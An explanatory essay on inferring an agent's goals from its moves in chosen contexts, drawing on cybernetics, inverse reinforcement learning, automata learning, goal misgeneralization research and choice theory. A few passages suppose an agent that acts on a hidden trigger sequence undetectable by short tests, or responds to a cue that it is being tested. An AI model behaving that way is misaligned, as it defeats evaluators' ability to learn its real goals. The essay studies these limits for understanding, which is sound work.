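# Inferring the goals of an opaque agent from its moves in chosen contexts

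## What does it mean to treat an agent as a black box?

Researchers in several fields have long tried to work out what an agent wants from what it does. Economists infer preferences from purchases, psychologists ask what a rat in a maze has learned, and artificial intelligence researchers call their version of the problem inverse reinforcement learning. An agent here is anything that takes in its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a trading program. The observer inferring its goals cannot see inside it, but can place it in a situation, record what it does, and then try a different situation.

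A black box is a system known only by its inputs and outputs. To treat an agent as one, the observer sets aside evidence such as brain scans and source code and asks how much can be learned from a record of situations and responses alone. This choice of evidence does not imply that the inside of the agent is empty or simple.

### The agent as a table

Russell and Norvig, in the textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents*, start from the observation that an agent's choice can depend on everything it has perceived so far, and cannot depend on anything it has not perceived. That is enough to describe its behaviour as a mathematical function:

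move = f(context)

A context is everything the agent could use in choosing: the options open to it, what it perceives, what it remembers, and any sign that someone is testing it. A move is the option the agent takes. The agent's policy is the complete list of its moves, one for each context.

Russell and Norvig give the example of a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. The cleaner perceives which square it is on and whether that square is dirty. If the square is dirty, it sucks; otherwise it moves to the other square. One can write this behavior as a table, with "A, clean" giving "right", "A, dirty" giving "suck", and so on. Russell and Norvig point out that someone experimenting with an agent could in principle construct the whole table by trying every possible sequence of percepts and recording the response.

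Completing the table is possible only in principle, because the cleaner might respond to its history as well as to the square in front of it, so the table needs a row for every sequence of percepts. There are four sequences of length one, sixteen of length two, and 1,398,100 of length ten or less. With no limit on length, the table is infinite. Nearly all of those rows are redundant for this cleaner, which reacts only to its latest percept, but an outside observer can't know that beforehand. Testing each sequence once is enough only if the agent is deterministic, meaning that it always makes the same move in the same context. If the agent chooses at random, the observer has to repeat each sequence many times to estimate the probability of each move.

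The table describes the agent from outside. A program or a nervous system produces the moves, and different programs can produce the same moves. In *Agents and Environments*, Poole and Mackworth describe a household agent that buys toilet paper. It orders four dozen rolls when stock is below five dozen and the price is under 90% of the average for the past 20 days. Otherwise, it orders a dozen if stock is below a dozen, and nothing if it isn't. One program for this stores 20 days of prices. A simpler one stores only a running estimate of the average. The two place identical orders as long as the price is steady. After a sudden spike their orders can differ, because the old price leaves the stored list after 20 days but still affects the running estimate. An observer who had tried only steady prices would draw up the same table for both.

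More abstract work describes agents the same way. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an agent, in which each action is a function of all earlier actions, observations and rewards.

### Levers and dials

The black-box method took shape in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, which emerged in the 1940s. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed studying any object, animal or machine, by its output and the relation of that output to its input, deliberately leaving out its internal structure. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that would extrapolate from tracking data to where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. A gunner can only watch the aircraft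 and cannot have the pilot repeat an approach with one thing changed.

Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, gave the observer a more active role. He traced the problem to electrical engineering, where an engineer is given a sealed box, may apply any voltages or shocks to its input terminals, and must deduce what he can about the contents from what he observes at the output terminals. Sometimes the problem arose in practice, as when a secret, sealed bombsight went wrong and someone had to decide, without opening it, whether it was worth sending back for repair. Ashby thought a clinician testing a patient with brain damage was in much the same position, as was a psychologist with a rat in a maze.

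He pictures the inputs as levers and the outputs as dials. The experimenter sets the levers, reads the dials, and keeps a log of both, which Ashby calls the protocol. In his worked example the lever has two settings, α and β, and the dial has four readings, f, g, h and j. A log of 17 moments contains 16 transitions from one reading to the next. Sorted by lever setting and current reading, they give this table of next readings:

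| Lever setting | Dial at f | Dial at g | Dial at h | Dial at j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | f | j | j | f |
| β | h | no observation | h | f |

Whenever a combination of lever setting and dial reading recurs in the log, the same reading follows. For example, all three times the lever was at β and the dial at f, the next reading was h. The lever setting and current reading together are the context, and the next reading is the move.

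The experimenter can't fill the empty cell by trying β at g, because the box showed g only at the very start and no lever setting brings it back. Ashby calls such states inaccessible. One of his examples is an enemy mine that explodes during the investigation. A milder one is an animal that learns, since no simple manipulation returns it to its untaught condition. Psychologists get round this by using a fresh animal, which works only if they are studying the species and not the individual.

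Ashby also argued that, for given inputs and outputs, all the knowledge an observer can get from a black box is a re-coding of the protocol, the log of those inputs and outputs. The log doesn't determine the wiring, for instance, because indefinitely many relay networks produce any given behaviour, as Claude Shannon had shown. An inferred goal is subject to the same limit, so it has to come from the log together with whatever assumptions the observer brings to it.

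### Recording, predicting and explaining

Suppose a robot stands in front of two doors, left and right. The observer puts a parcel behind one door and a charger behind the same door or the other one. Labels show the robot where each item is. The robot goes through one door and gets whatever is there.

An observer can record the robot's moves in a log, with entries such as "parcel right, charger left; went right". The log covers only past moves, so to predict, the observer needs a rule that gives the robot's move in a context before the robot makes it. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, define a model of another agent as a function that takes some part of the observed history and returns a prediction about that agent, such as its next action, type or goals. Such a rule need not mention goals. In fictitious play, a method from early game theory, each player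 assumes that the other will choose moves with the same frequencies as in the past. An observer who had seen the robot go left on 70 trials out of 100 could predict left every time and do fairly well without knowing the robot's goal.

Explaining the moves by a goal goes further, since it claims that the robot went right *because* the parcel was there. The environment is the set of rules by which moves lead to outcomes. Here, the robot gets whatever is behind the door it goes through. One environment can give rise to many contexts, and this one gives rise to four, depending on where the two items are. A goal is a ranking or scoring of outcomes that is meant to explain and predict the agent's moves, but it cannot do so alone. Someone who knows that the robot wants the parcel but has not seen the labels cannot predict which door it will choose.

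A reward function expresses a goal as a number for each state or step, such as 1 for ending up with the parcel and 0 for anything else. In reinforcement learning, the reward function is given, and an algorithm looks for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, describe inverse reinforcement learning as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The main difficulty, they note, is that for any observed policy, a large set of reward functions would make it optimal. If we raise the robot's reward for the parcel from 1 to 50, or add half a point for the charger, the best door stays the same in every arrangement. A reward of zero for everything makes all moves equally good, so it fits any log of moves.

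### Why a goal and not just the table

Observers hardly ever have the complete table. If they did, they could predict each move by looking up the row, and would have little practical use for a goal. With ten different items behind the two doors instead of two, there are 1,024 possible arrangements. After 20 trials, each with a different arrangement, 1,004 rows are still empty, but the hypothesis "it wants the parcel" predicts the robot's choice in every one. If someone builds a third door, the old table has no row for the new situation, but the hypothesis still predicts that the robot will go where the parcel is.

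Ng and Russell argued that the reward function, rather than the policy, is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable ...", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*.

But those 1,004 forecasts can be wrong. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, accept that our ability to predict complex agents depends on attributing goals to them, but they deny that goal-directedness can be measured objectively. On their view, such a measure indicates only how well a formal model fits the system. They ask whether a mouse that runs towards a piece of cheese wants that piece, any cheese, or just to stave off hunger. All three goals fit the runs so far, but they lead to different predictions once somebody changes what is in the maze. One can grant most of this and still use goals as the observer does here, as compact hypotheses about a table with most of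 its rows missing. Further trials can then show whether such a hypothesis is any good.

### Telling the parcel from the charger

Take three hypotheses about the robot: it wants the parcel, it wants the charger, or it always goes left and ignores the labels. Assume that it reads the labels correctly and can open both doors. The moves in the four arrangements would be:

| Arrangement | Wants the parcel | Wants the charger | Always goes left |
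|---|---|---|---|
| Both on the left | left | left | left |
| Both on the right | right | right | left |
| Parcel left, charger right | left | right | left |
| Parcel right, charger left | right | left | left |

With both items on the left, the robot goes left under all three hypotheses, so repeating that trial can't show which one is true. No other single trial can distinguish all three either, because each trial has only two possible results. Two trials are enough if the observer puts both items on the right in the first, then the parcel on the right and the charger on the left in the second. A robot that wants the parcel goes right both times, one that wants the charger goes right and then left, and one that always goes left goes left both times.

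A fourth possible result, left and then right, fits none of the hypotheses. It would fit a robot that avoids the charger, and it would show that the list of hypotheses was too short. The list can also be too short without the results revealing it. For example, a parcel-seeking robot goes right both times, but so does a robot that always goes right. To rule out the second robot, the observer needs a trial with the parcel on the left. The arrangement with both items on the left could not distinguish the original hypotheses, but it would work here, because how much a context reveals depends on which hypotheses the observer is still considering.

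Experimenters have run this test on real agents for decades. *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) reviews the version for rats. A rat repeatedly starts from the north arm of a cross-shaped maze and finds food in the west arm. It may have learned to go to the food's location or to turn right, and both would produce the same behavior during training. To find out which it learned, the experimenter starts the rat from the south arm, where a right turn leads east, away from the food's usual location, and a left turn leads to it.

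The answers varied. In dry mazes, most rats went to the place after limited training and made the habitual turn after extensive training. Rooms with plenty of visible landmarks favoured the place, and stress favoured the turn. By the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Restle had concluded that rats are not by nature one kind of learner or the other. A single probe trial can show which strategy one rat used on one day, but the experimenters had wanted to learn a good deal more from it.

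*Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* (Robson and Kuhlmeier, 2016) describes a well-known experiment by Amanda Woodward in which infants are the observers. Babies of six and nine months watched a hand reach repeatedly for one of two objects until they lost interest. The experimenter then swapped the objects' positions. The infants looked longer when the hand reached to the old position for the other object than when it reached to the new position for the original object. They had apparently taken the reach as aimed at the object, not at that side of the table.

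Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did the same to a program they had trained to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and earns a reward by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the program generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with the same result. This ruled out "get the coin" as the program's goal, but the goal could still have been "move right" or "go to the wall", since either would have produced the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues ran further experiments to distinguish between those two, and the results favoured "move right".

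## What do determinism and predictability assume?

Two trials were enough to tell the parcel-seeking, charger-seeking and left-going robots apart because each of them would make the same move again in the same arrangement. A real robot might not. Even if it did, the observer might have no way of knowing its move beforehand. People who call an agent predictable can mean any of these claims:

- The same context always yields the same move. This is determinism, and it concerns the agent alone.
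- The observer could work out the move before the agent makes it. This is predictability, which has weak and strong formal versions and depends on the observer's knowledge and computing power as well as on the agent.
- The observer does work it out. A prediction is an event, and the agent may find out about it.

A chess program with no random element makes the same move whenever it is given the same position and settings. A weaker player still can't predict all its moves, since anyone who could would be able to play as well as the program. Conversely, a robot that goes left by chance 99 times in 100 isn't deterministic, but an observer who always predicts "left" will rarely be wrong.

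### One trial per context

If the robot is deterministic, the observer needs only one trial per context, and any change of move shows that the context has changed. For example, if the robot goes right on Monday and left on Tuesday with the items in the same places, something else must have differed. Perhaps the battery was lower, or the robot remembered Monday.

A log alone can't refute determinism, because an observer can always attribute a change of move to an unrecorded difference. The assumption becomes testable once the observer lists everything that counts as the context, such as "the positions of the two items and nothing else". If the moves still vary while everything on the list stays the same, either the list is too short or the robot isn't deterministic.

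Determinism also limits what an observer can infer about an agent's goals. Raising the parcel's reward from 1 to 50 did not change the robot's best door, so its choice shows which item it ranks higher, but not by how much. Repeating the trial produces the same move. To learn how strong the preference is, the observer needs different contexts, such as gambles in which the parcel is behind a door only half the time, or else an agent whose choices vary.

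### A robot that alternates doors

Now suppose the robot ignores the labels and alternates between left and right. An observer who treats the items' positions as the whole context will see it go left about half the time in every arrangement, and may conclude that it is tossing a coin. The order of the moves is strong evidence against this, since a fair coin would produce eleven alternating moves only once in 1,024 attempts on average. If the observer counts the robot's memory of its last move as part of the context, the robot is deterministic again, because its last move determines its next one.

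In this case the last move reveals the robot's internal state. Often nothing on the outside does. Edward Moore, in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), asked what an experimenter can find out about such a state by applying inputs and watching outputs. His machines have a finite number of states. The current state fixes the output, and the current state and the input together fix the next state. One of his examples has four states, which we can picture as a box with a lamp and two buttons:

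| State | Lamp | Next state after button 0 | Next state after button 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | dark | D | C |
| B | dark | A | C |
| C | dark | D | D |
| D | lit | B | B |

The experimenter has this table but doesn't know which state the box is in. If the lamp is dark, the box must be in A, B or C. Suppose the experimenter presses 0 and the lamp lights. The box was in A or C, but it is now in D either way, so no further presses can show which it was. Pressing 1 first sends both A and B to C, so later presses can't tell those two apart. The experimenter can distinguish any two of the dark states, but no single run of presses is sure to identify the starting state among all three. Moore compared this to the uncertainty principle in physics.

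A reset solves the problem, because the experimenter can press 0, return the box to its starting state, and then press 1. If the lamp lights both times, the box started in C. If the lamp lights only after 0, the box started in A, and if it never lights, the box started in B. Several identical boxes in the same starting state would work just as well, and psychologists use fresh animals in the same way.

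### How long does a test have to be?

An experimenter who doesn't have the table can infer less. Moore proved that for any experiment on a machine, some other machine would give the same results but behave differently under further testing. For example, a robot that seeks the parcel for 1,000 trials and the charger after that will produce the same log over those trials as a robot that always seeks the parcel.

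A limit on the number of internal states helps, though, because the robot that switches needs enough of them to count to 1,000. If two machines have at most *n* states each and behave differently, some sequence of fewer than 2*n* inputs, applied from the starting state, will reveal the difference. For machines with at most ten states and two possible inputs, an experimenter who can reset the machine needs to try only the 524,288 sequences of 19 inputs.

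That is a lot of trials for a ten-state machine, and in the worst case the number grows exponentially. The standard example is a combination lock, which also goes back to Moore. Suppose the lock has two buttons and a combination of 20 presses, and any wrong press jams it until someone resets it. It needs only 22 states: one for each number of correct presses from 0 to 20, and one for being jammed. But someone who tries every sequence of up to 19 presses will see the lock do nothing. There are 1,048,576 sequences of 20 presses, and each trial rules out only one.

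Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, proved that no better method exists. She imagined an adversary who hasn't settled on a combination and answers "no" to each attempt for as long as another combination remains possible. For a combination of *n* presses, the experimenter must then make 2ⁿ − 1 attempts, even if they may also guess the lock's whole design and hear whether the guess is right.

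A robot could work like this lock, seeking the parcel except after one particular sequence of 20 arrangements. Every short test would support the hypothesis that it wants the parcel. Such a robot is unlikely to arise by accident, and an observer may have good reason to set the possibility aside. But that reason has to come from knowing something about how the robot was made, because the short tests would give the same results either way.

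### Learning with a teacher

In 1987, a year before that paper, Angluin showed that the task becomes manageable if the learner also has help from a teacher who knows the machine. Her algorithm uses two kinds of query. In a membership query, the learner finds out how the machine responds to a particular sequence of inputs, which an observer can do by resetting the machine and trying the sequence. In an equivalence query, the learner makes a complete guess at the machine, and the teacher either confirms it or supplies a counterexample, a sequence on which the guess is wrong.

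D'Souza (2020), in *Model Learning*, works through an example that amounts to a lamp with two buttons, *a* and *b*. The lamp is lit whenever each button has been pressed an even number of times. The learner first tries a few short sequences and finds the lamp lit after no presses and after *aa*, and dark after *a*, *b* and *ab*. A two-state machine fits these results, so the learner proposes it. The teacher replies with the counterexample *bb*, after which the real lamp is lit but the proposed machine predicts it is dark.

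The learner looks for states that it has wrongly merged. The lamp is dark after *a* and also after *b*, but pressing *a* next lights it only in the first case, so these must be different states. The next guess, which has three states, fails on *abb* because it treats the states after *ab* and after *b* as the same. Separating them gives four states, and the teacher confirms that this guess is correct. The learner has made three guesses and recorded the lamp's response to 27 sequences. Angluin reports that, in general, the running time is polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample, which avoids the exponential growth of exhaustive testing.

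The learner gets much of its information from the counterexamples. If it first guesses that the combination lock never opens, the only possible counterexample is the combination.

An observer of a black box has no such teacher, so they usually run many more tests and treat any surprise as a counterexample. Without a limit on the number of states, the absence of surprises never proves the guess right, but the method works well on small devices. D'Souza cites a study in which Aarts and colleagues learned models of European bank cards, with four to eight states each, using between 855 and 1,696 queries per card. In another study, Chalupar and colleagues built a Lego robot to press the keys of a smartcard reader for internet banking, and their four-state model exposed a security flaw.

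### Agents that choose at random

Some agents vary their moves even when the observer holds fixed everything that they can. A common model of the probabilities is the Boltzmann choice formula. If the parcel and charger are behind different doors, and the robot's goal gives them the scores U(parcel) and U(charger), then

P(parcel) = e^(β × U(parcel)) / (e^(β × U(parcel)) + e^(β × U(charger)))

The number β measures how closely the robot's choices follow its scores. At β = 0 it chooses as if by tossing a fair coin, and as β increases it comes closer to always taking the item with the higher score.

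Let β be 1, and let the parcel be worth 3 and the charger 0. The robot chooses the parcel with probability e³/(e³ + 1), or about 95.3%. If we replace the charger with a lamp worth 2, the probability falls to about 73.1%. A deterministic robot would take the parcel every time in both cases. Here the frequencies differ, and the observer can infer the difference in scores from them, because the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), equals β times that difference. The difference is 3 for the charger and 1 for the lamp, so the robot prefers the parcel to the charger three times as strongly as it prefers the parcel to the lamp.

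The observer can test the formula on a new pairing. The lamp's score is 2 higher than the charger's, so if the formula holds, the robot should choose the lamp about 88.1% of the time. If it chose the lamp only 60% of the time, no set of scores would make the formula fit all its choices.

Measuring strength in this way takes many trials. In 100 trials, a robot with a 73.1% chance of choosing the parcel will usually choose it between 64 and 82 times, so the estimated difference will usually fall between about 0.6 and 1.5. A thousand trials narrow that range to about 0.86 to 1.15. If the robot is nearly deterministic, the method fails in practice. With β = 20 and a difference of 1, the robot would make the less-preferred choice about once in 485 million trials. The frequencies also let us estimate only β multiplied by the difference. Scores of 3 and 0 with β = 1 lead to the same choices as scores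 of 1 and 0 with β = 3, so we can't always distinguish a strong preference from a weaker one that the robot follows more carefully.

One can redescribe any random agent as a deterministic one with an unseen input:

move = f(context, seed)

A program's random number generator computes all its seemingly random numbers from a starting number called the seed. Suppose the robot draws a number between 0 and 1 and takes the parcel if the number is below 0.731. Anyone who knew the seed could work out the number and therefore the move. If the observer can set the seed, as programmers do to reproduce a run, one trial per context is enough again. Otherwise, describing the robot as deterministic given its seed is correct but doesn't help much, because the seed changes from trial to trial and the observer still learns only how often the robot makes each move.

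In economics, the unseen input is often the agent's taste at that moment. A random utility model assumes that the agent draws a ranking of the options on each occasion and takes the best one available. With four or more options, even perfect knowledge of the choice frequencies may not reveal which rankings it draws. Take two robots, each of which draws one of two rankings with equal probability:

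| | Possible ranking, best first | Other possible ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | parcel, charger, lamp, toolbox | charger, parcel, toolbox, lamp |
| Robot 2 | parcel, charger, toolbox, lamp | charger, parcel, lamp, toolbox |

Each robot chooses between the parcel and the charger whenever both are available, and takes each half the time. If only one of them is available, the robot takes it. If the choice is between the lamp and the toolbox, it takes each half the time. The two robots' frequencies match in every selection, although they have no ranking in common. An observer could tell them apart only if each robot kept the same ranking for two choices in a row. After choosing the parcel over the charger, Robot 1 would then choose the lamp over the toolbox, while Robot 2 would choose the toolbox.

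### When the agent hears the prediction

Suppose the observer announces whether the robot will choose the left or right door, and the robot always goes through the other one. The robot is deterministic, and the observer may know its whole table of responses, yet every announcement turns out wrong. The observer can still predict the move privately, by saying "left" aloud and writing "right" on a slip of paper. An announcement is part of the context, so it comes true only if the robot responds to it by making the announced move. Such an announcement would be a fixed point of the robot's response function, and this robot's function has none.

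Other responses do have a fixed point. The economist Herbert Simon showed that a pollster can sometimes publish an exactly correct forecast even though voters react to it. For example, if some voters favour the underdog, a candidate's share of the vote might be 66% minus a tenth of the share the pollster forecasts. If the pollster forecasts 60%, the candidate gets 60%. *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, by the philosopher Scriven (1965), objects that voters' reaction may change abruptly at 50%, where the forecast winner changes. If the candidate would get 55% after any forecast of up to 50%, and 45% after any higher one, no published forecast can be right.

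Scriven's main argument does not require the prediction to be announced. He considers a "contrapredictive" agent, which cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about which option it ends up with. Suppose the agent knows all the information the predictor is using and can work out in time what that information implies about its choice. If the information correctly implied that the agent would go left, the agent would work this out and go right, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning applies to every option, so the information must imply either a false prediction or none at all.

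Keeping the prediction secret doesn't help a predictor in this position. As Scriven put it, "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." He concluded that determinism does not imply predictability, even in principle. The choice has causes, and someone can explain it exactly afterwards, but the predictor could not have inferred it beforehand. He thought the argument also applied to computers, since a programmer could easily give one the motive to avoid prediction.

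Lewis and Richardson, in their 1966 reply *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, explain why the predictor can't succeed by working out a prediction and then reversing it, which is many people's first suggestion. The agent reproduces whatever prediction the predictor finally reaches, after any number of reversals, and then does something else. Their own objection concerns the amount of calculation. Scriven took for granted that the predictor and the agent could both finish, but to do so each has to work through the other's calculation.

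Suppose that working through someone else's calculation takes one more step than the calculation itself. An agent that can do 1,000 steps loses to a predictor that can do 1,001, because it runs out of time before it discovers the prediction. An agent that can do 1,002 steps beats that predictor. Each needs more steps than the other to finish, so they can never both finish. Lewis and Richardson argue that Scriven's conclusion seemed to follow because "both can do enough calculation" is ambiguous. Each can in principle do enough against any given opponent, but it doesn't follow that both can do enough against each other.

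An agent with no deadline might put off its choice until it has worked out the prediction. Lewis and Richardson reply that a predictor could be equally patient, and then neither would ever stop. They deny that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

This is a convincing reply to the claim that some agent could defeat every possible predictor. Lewis and Richardson accept the weaker claim that for any predictor there is some agent it cannot predict. Whether an agent is predictable therefore depends on who is predicting it and on how much the agent knows about them. The predictor in this debate has perfect knowledge of the agent and the laws that govern it. An observer of a black box is in some ways worse off, with only a record of moves, but can at least try to hide that record and any predictions based on it from the agent.

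### Closed and open boxes

*Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced philosophers to Newcomb's problem, in which an agent knows that its choice has been predicted but can't see the prediction. Before you choose, a being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices puts $1,000 in an open box. It also puts $1 million in a closed box if it predicts that you will take only that box, and nothing if it predicts that you will take both. Some philosophers would take only the closed box, because people who do so almost always get the million. Others would take both, because their choice can't change what is already in the closed box.

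You know the rules, but you can't see what is in the closed box. This matters to an observer because it makes your context the same whether the being has predicted that you will take one box or two. If you are deterministic, you will make the same move in either case, so there is a correct prediction for the being to make.

Now make the closed box transparent. Its contents reveal the prediction, so there are two contexts, and a deterministic agent needs a move for each. That allows four policies:

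| If the million is there | If the box is empty | Predictions that would come true |
|---|---|---|
| takes one box | takes one box | "one box" |
| takes both | takes both | "both boxes" |
| takes one box | takes both | either |
| takes both | takes one box | neither |

The agent in the last row behaves like the robot that goes through the other door. The being may know this agent's policy perfectly, but it can't both fill the box according to the rules and predict correctly. The agent in the third row will make either prediction come true, so a correct prediction doesn't show that the being knew anything about that agent.

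An agent can learn what has been predicted about it without being told. Brilliant's *Newcomb's Paradox* compares the transparent version to a story in which a driver offers a hitchhiker a lift only after predicting that the hitchhiker will pay $100 on reaching town. By the time they arrive, the hitchhiker knows what the driver predicted from having been given the lift. In Scriven's example, an insurance agent refuses collision cover to a motorist with a bad record. The motorist can tell that the insurance agent expects another accident, and may drive more carefully as a result. If the insurance agent later checks the prediction against the motorist's record, the refusal has to count as part of the context.

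## What must a context contain?

A context must contain everything the agent could use to choose its move, such as the lift, from which the hitchhiker can infer what the driver predicted. Leaving something out can make a deterministic agent look random, as it did with the robot that alternates doors.

If two situations differ only in ways that the agent can't detect, they are the same context. A deterministic agent has to make the same move in both, and a random agent has to make each move with the same probability in both.

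### Situations that the agent cannot tell apart

Suppose the labels have fallen off the two doors, so the robot can't know where the parcel is, and it always goes left. Its context is the same whether the parcel is on the left or the right. An observer who can see behind the doors and watches it go left in both cases therefore can't conclude that it isn't interested in the parcel, because it might act differently if it knew where the parcel was.

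Game theorists handle this with information sets. They draw a game as a tree in which every point has its own history of earlier moves and chance events, such as the deal of the cards. When a player has to move at several points and can't tell them apart, those points form an information set, and the player's strategy must give one move for the whole set. For example, a card player who can't see whether the opponent holds a king or a queen can't plan to bet against the queen and fold against the king. If I(s) is the information set that contains situation s, the agent's policy has the form

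move = f(I(s))

An agent's memory partly determines which situations it can tell apart. In a corridor with two identical turnings and a parcel down the second, a robot that counts turnings can pass the first and take the second. A deterministic robot with no memory is in the same context at both turnings, so it either takes the first or passes both, and never reaches the parcel even if its goal is to get there.

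In *Agents and Environments*, Poole and Mackworth define an agent's history at a given time as everything it has perceived so far, including its current percept, together with every command it has already issued. The agent can't consult this history directly. It has only its current percept and its belief state, which is whatever it has remembered. Two functions describe how it uses them:

next belief state = remember(belief state, percept)

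move = command(belief state, percept)

If the household agent that orders toilet paper stores only a running estimate of the average price, two price histories that produce the same estimate are the same context, as long as today's price and stock are also the same. For the version that stores 20 days of prices, those histories are usually different contexts.

An observer can't see the agent's belief state, but can record the whole history instead. If the agent is deterministic and always starts with the same belief state, the first percept determines the second belief state, that state and the second percept determine the third, and so on up to the current move. The history therefore determines the move, however much of it the agent remembers. But because the history gets longer at every step, it never recurs within a run, so the observer can repeat a context only by resetting the agent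 or using a fresh copy.

### A lamp that the observer ignores

Now put the labels back and hang a lamp in the room. The robot goes to the parcel when the lamp is lit and to the charger when it is dark, perhaps because it makes deliveries only in working hours. Four trials might go like this:

| Trial | Parcel | Charger | Lamp | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | right | lit | left |
| 2 | left | right | dark | right |
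| 3 | right | left | lit | right |
| 4 | right | left | dark | left |

An observer who doesn't record the lamp will see the robot make opposite moves in trials 1 and 2, and again in trials 3 and 4, although the items are in the same places within each pair. The robot will therefore look inconsistent or random. If the lamp is lit on 70% of trials, the robot will choose the parcel about 70% of the time. Using the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, the observer will estimate that the parcel scores ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, more than the charger. But this estimate depends only on how often someone switches on the lamp. If they start leaving it on, the robot will take the parcel every time.

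*Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) describes a diner who prefers cold salad to hot soup in warm weather and soup to salad in cold weather. A log of the diner's choices that left out the weather would look much like the robot's, though nobody would call the diner inconsistent. The lamp could also be a more worrying cue than the weather, such as a sign that someone is testing the robot.

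When an agent seems inconsistent, the observer can at least tell that something is missing. Suppose instead that each door has its own lamp, that the robot ignores the items and goes wherever a lamp is lit, and that whoever hides the parcel always lights the lamp above it. The robot finds the parcel on every trial. An observer who leaves the lamps out of the context will conclude that the robot wants the parcel, and more trials of the same kind will only make the observer more confident.

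### Menus that carry information

The context includes every option on offer, even those the agent would never take. In a 1957 example by the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a restaurant customer is offered steak or fish and orders fish. When the waiter adds that frog's legs and fried snails are also available, the customer switches to steak. The customer doesn't want either of the new dishes, but in the customer's experience only good restaurants serve them, and a mediocre restaurant wouldn't know how to cook a steak.

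Bhattacharyya and colleagues treat the steak as a gamble whose odds depend on the menu. Suppose a good steak is worth 10 to the customer, a bad one 0 and the fish 6, so steak is the better order if the chance of a good one is above 60%. Suppose also that half of all restaurants are good, and that 80% of the good ones serve snails but only 10% of the others do. If snails are on the menu, the chance that the restaurant is good is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%. If they aren't, it is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or about 18%. The customer therefore orders steak when there are snails on the menu and fish when there aren't, even though each outcome is worth the same in both cases.

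The economist Amartya Sen gave more examples. In one, as Bhattacharyya and colleagues retell it, a woman accepts an invitation to coffee from a man she has just met. When he adds that they could also smoke marijuana, she turns down both offers and goes home, because she has learned something about him. In another, a guest at a party takes a pear from a tray with several pears and one apple. The guest would have taken an apple if there had been two, but thinks it rude to take the last one.

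The restaurant customer and the party guest respond to the menu for different reasons. The customer cares about the quality of the steak, which one can describe without mentioning the menu, and uses the menu as evidence of that quality. The guest's rule makes no sense unless one mentions what else is on the tray. One can test for this difference by giving each of them more information. Once the customer knows that the restaurant is good, adding snails to the menu should no longer matter, whereas telling the guest more about the apple shouldn't change the guest's choice.

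Luce and Raiffa also gave an example of a rule that refers to the menu. An arbitrator picks a settlement between two parties partly by comparing how far each falls short of the best it could get. Suppose some settlements become unavailable, so that the arbitrator's original choice now gives one party the best it could get while the other still falls short. The arbitrator then picks a different settlement, although the original is still available.

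In all these cases a change of menu reverses a choice between two options, which breaks one of the weakest consistency conditions in choice theory. *Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen, 1993) argues that nobody can decide whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms. An observer who hopes to infer the objectives from the choices therefore has to decide whether the last apple is the same option as any other apple before knowing whether the difference matters to the guest. *When x Becomes x′* (Hudík) observes that choice theorists have no systematic way to answer this question and rely on intuition and modelling skill.

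### Descriptions that are too fine

An observer can remove every inconsistency in an agent's choices by treating the same item on different menus as different options. *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List, 2016) describes someone who takes the apple when offered an apple, a banana and a coconut, but takes the banana when offered only the apple and the banana. No ranking of the three fruits fits both choices. But if an apple from a choice of three and an apple from a choice of two count as different options, and likewise for the banana, the person can consistently prefer the apple when there are three fruits and the banana when there are two.

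This works for any choices, because each option now appears in only one menu. As Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out, inconsistency becomes logically impossible, so the consistency conditions are no longer useful as tests. The ranking also can't predict choices from a new menu. Adding the date or the agent's whole history to the description has the same effect, since neither recurs. A robot that moved at random would count as perfectly consistent, because it could be described as preferring left at noon on Monday and right five minutes later.

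Dietrich and List compare this to an episode in astronomy. When Mercury did not follow the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, Urbain Le Verrier and others kept the theory and supposed that an unseen planet, Vulcan, was pulling Mercury off course. An observer can likewise defend any hypothesis about an agent's goal by supposing one more difference between contexts. Dietrich and List accept that every theory of choice needs some assumption about which options count as the same, but they want theorists to state that assumption openly.

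Bhattacharyya and colleagues propose a middle course, in which the observer specifies, for each option, which menus make no difference to it. For the party guest, taking an apple from a tray with two apples is the same as taking one from a tray with five, but taking the only apple is different. If the observer treats the tray as part of the option, the trays with up to ten apples and up to ten pears give 220 options, and no two trays share any. With the guest's distinction there are only four: the last apple, an apple that isn't the last, the last pear, and a pear that isn't the last.

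The four-option description can still fail. It would not fit a guest who always took an apple from a tray of two apples and five pears, but always took a pear from a tray of three apples and five pears. Bhattacharyya and colleagues prove that refining the options in this way can remove inconsistencies but never create them. A finer description therefore always fits at least as well as a coarser one, so a good fit doesn't show that the observer has drawn the right distinctions.

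### Properties that motivate the agent

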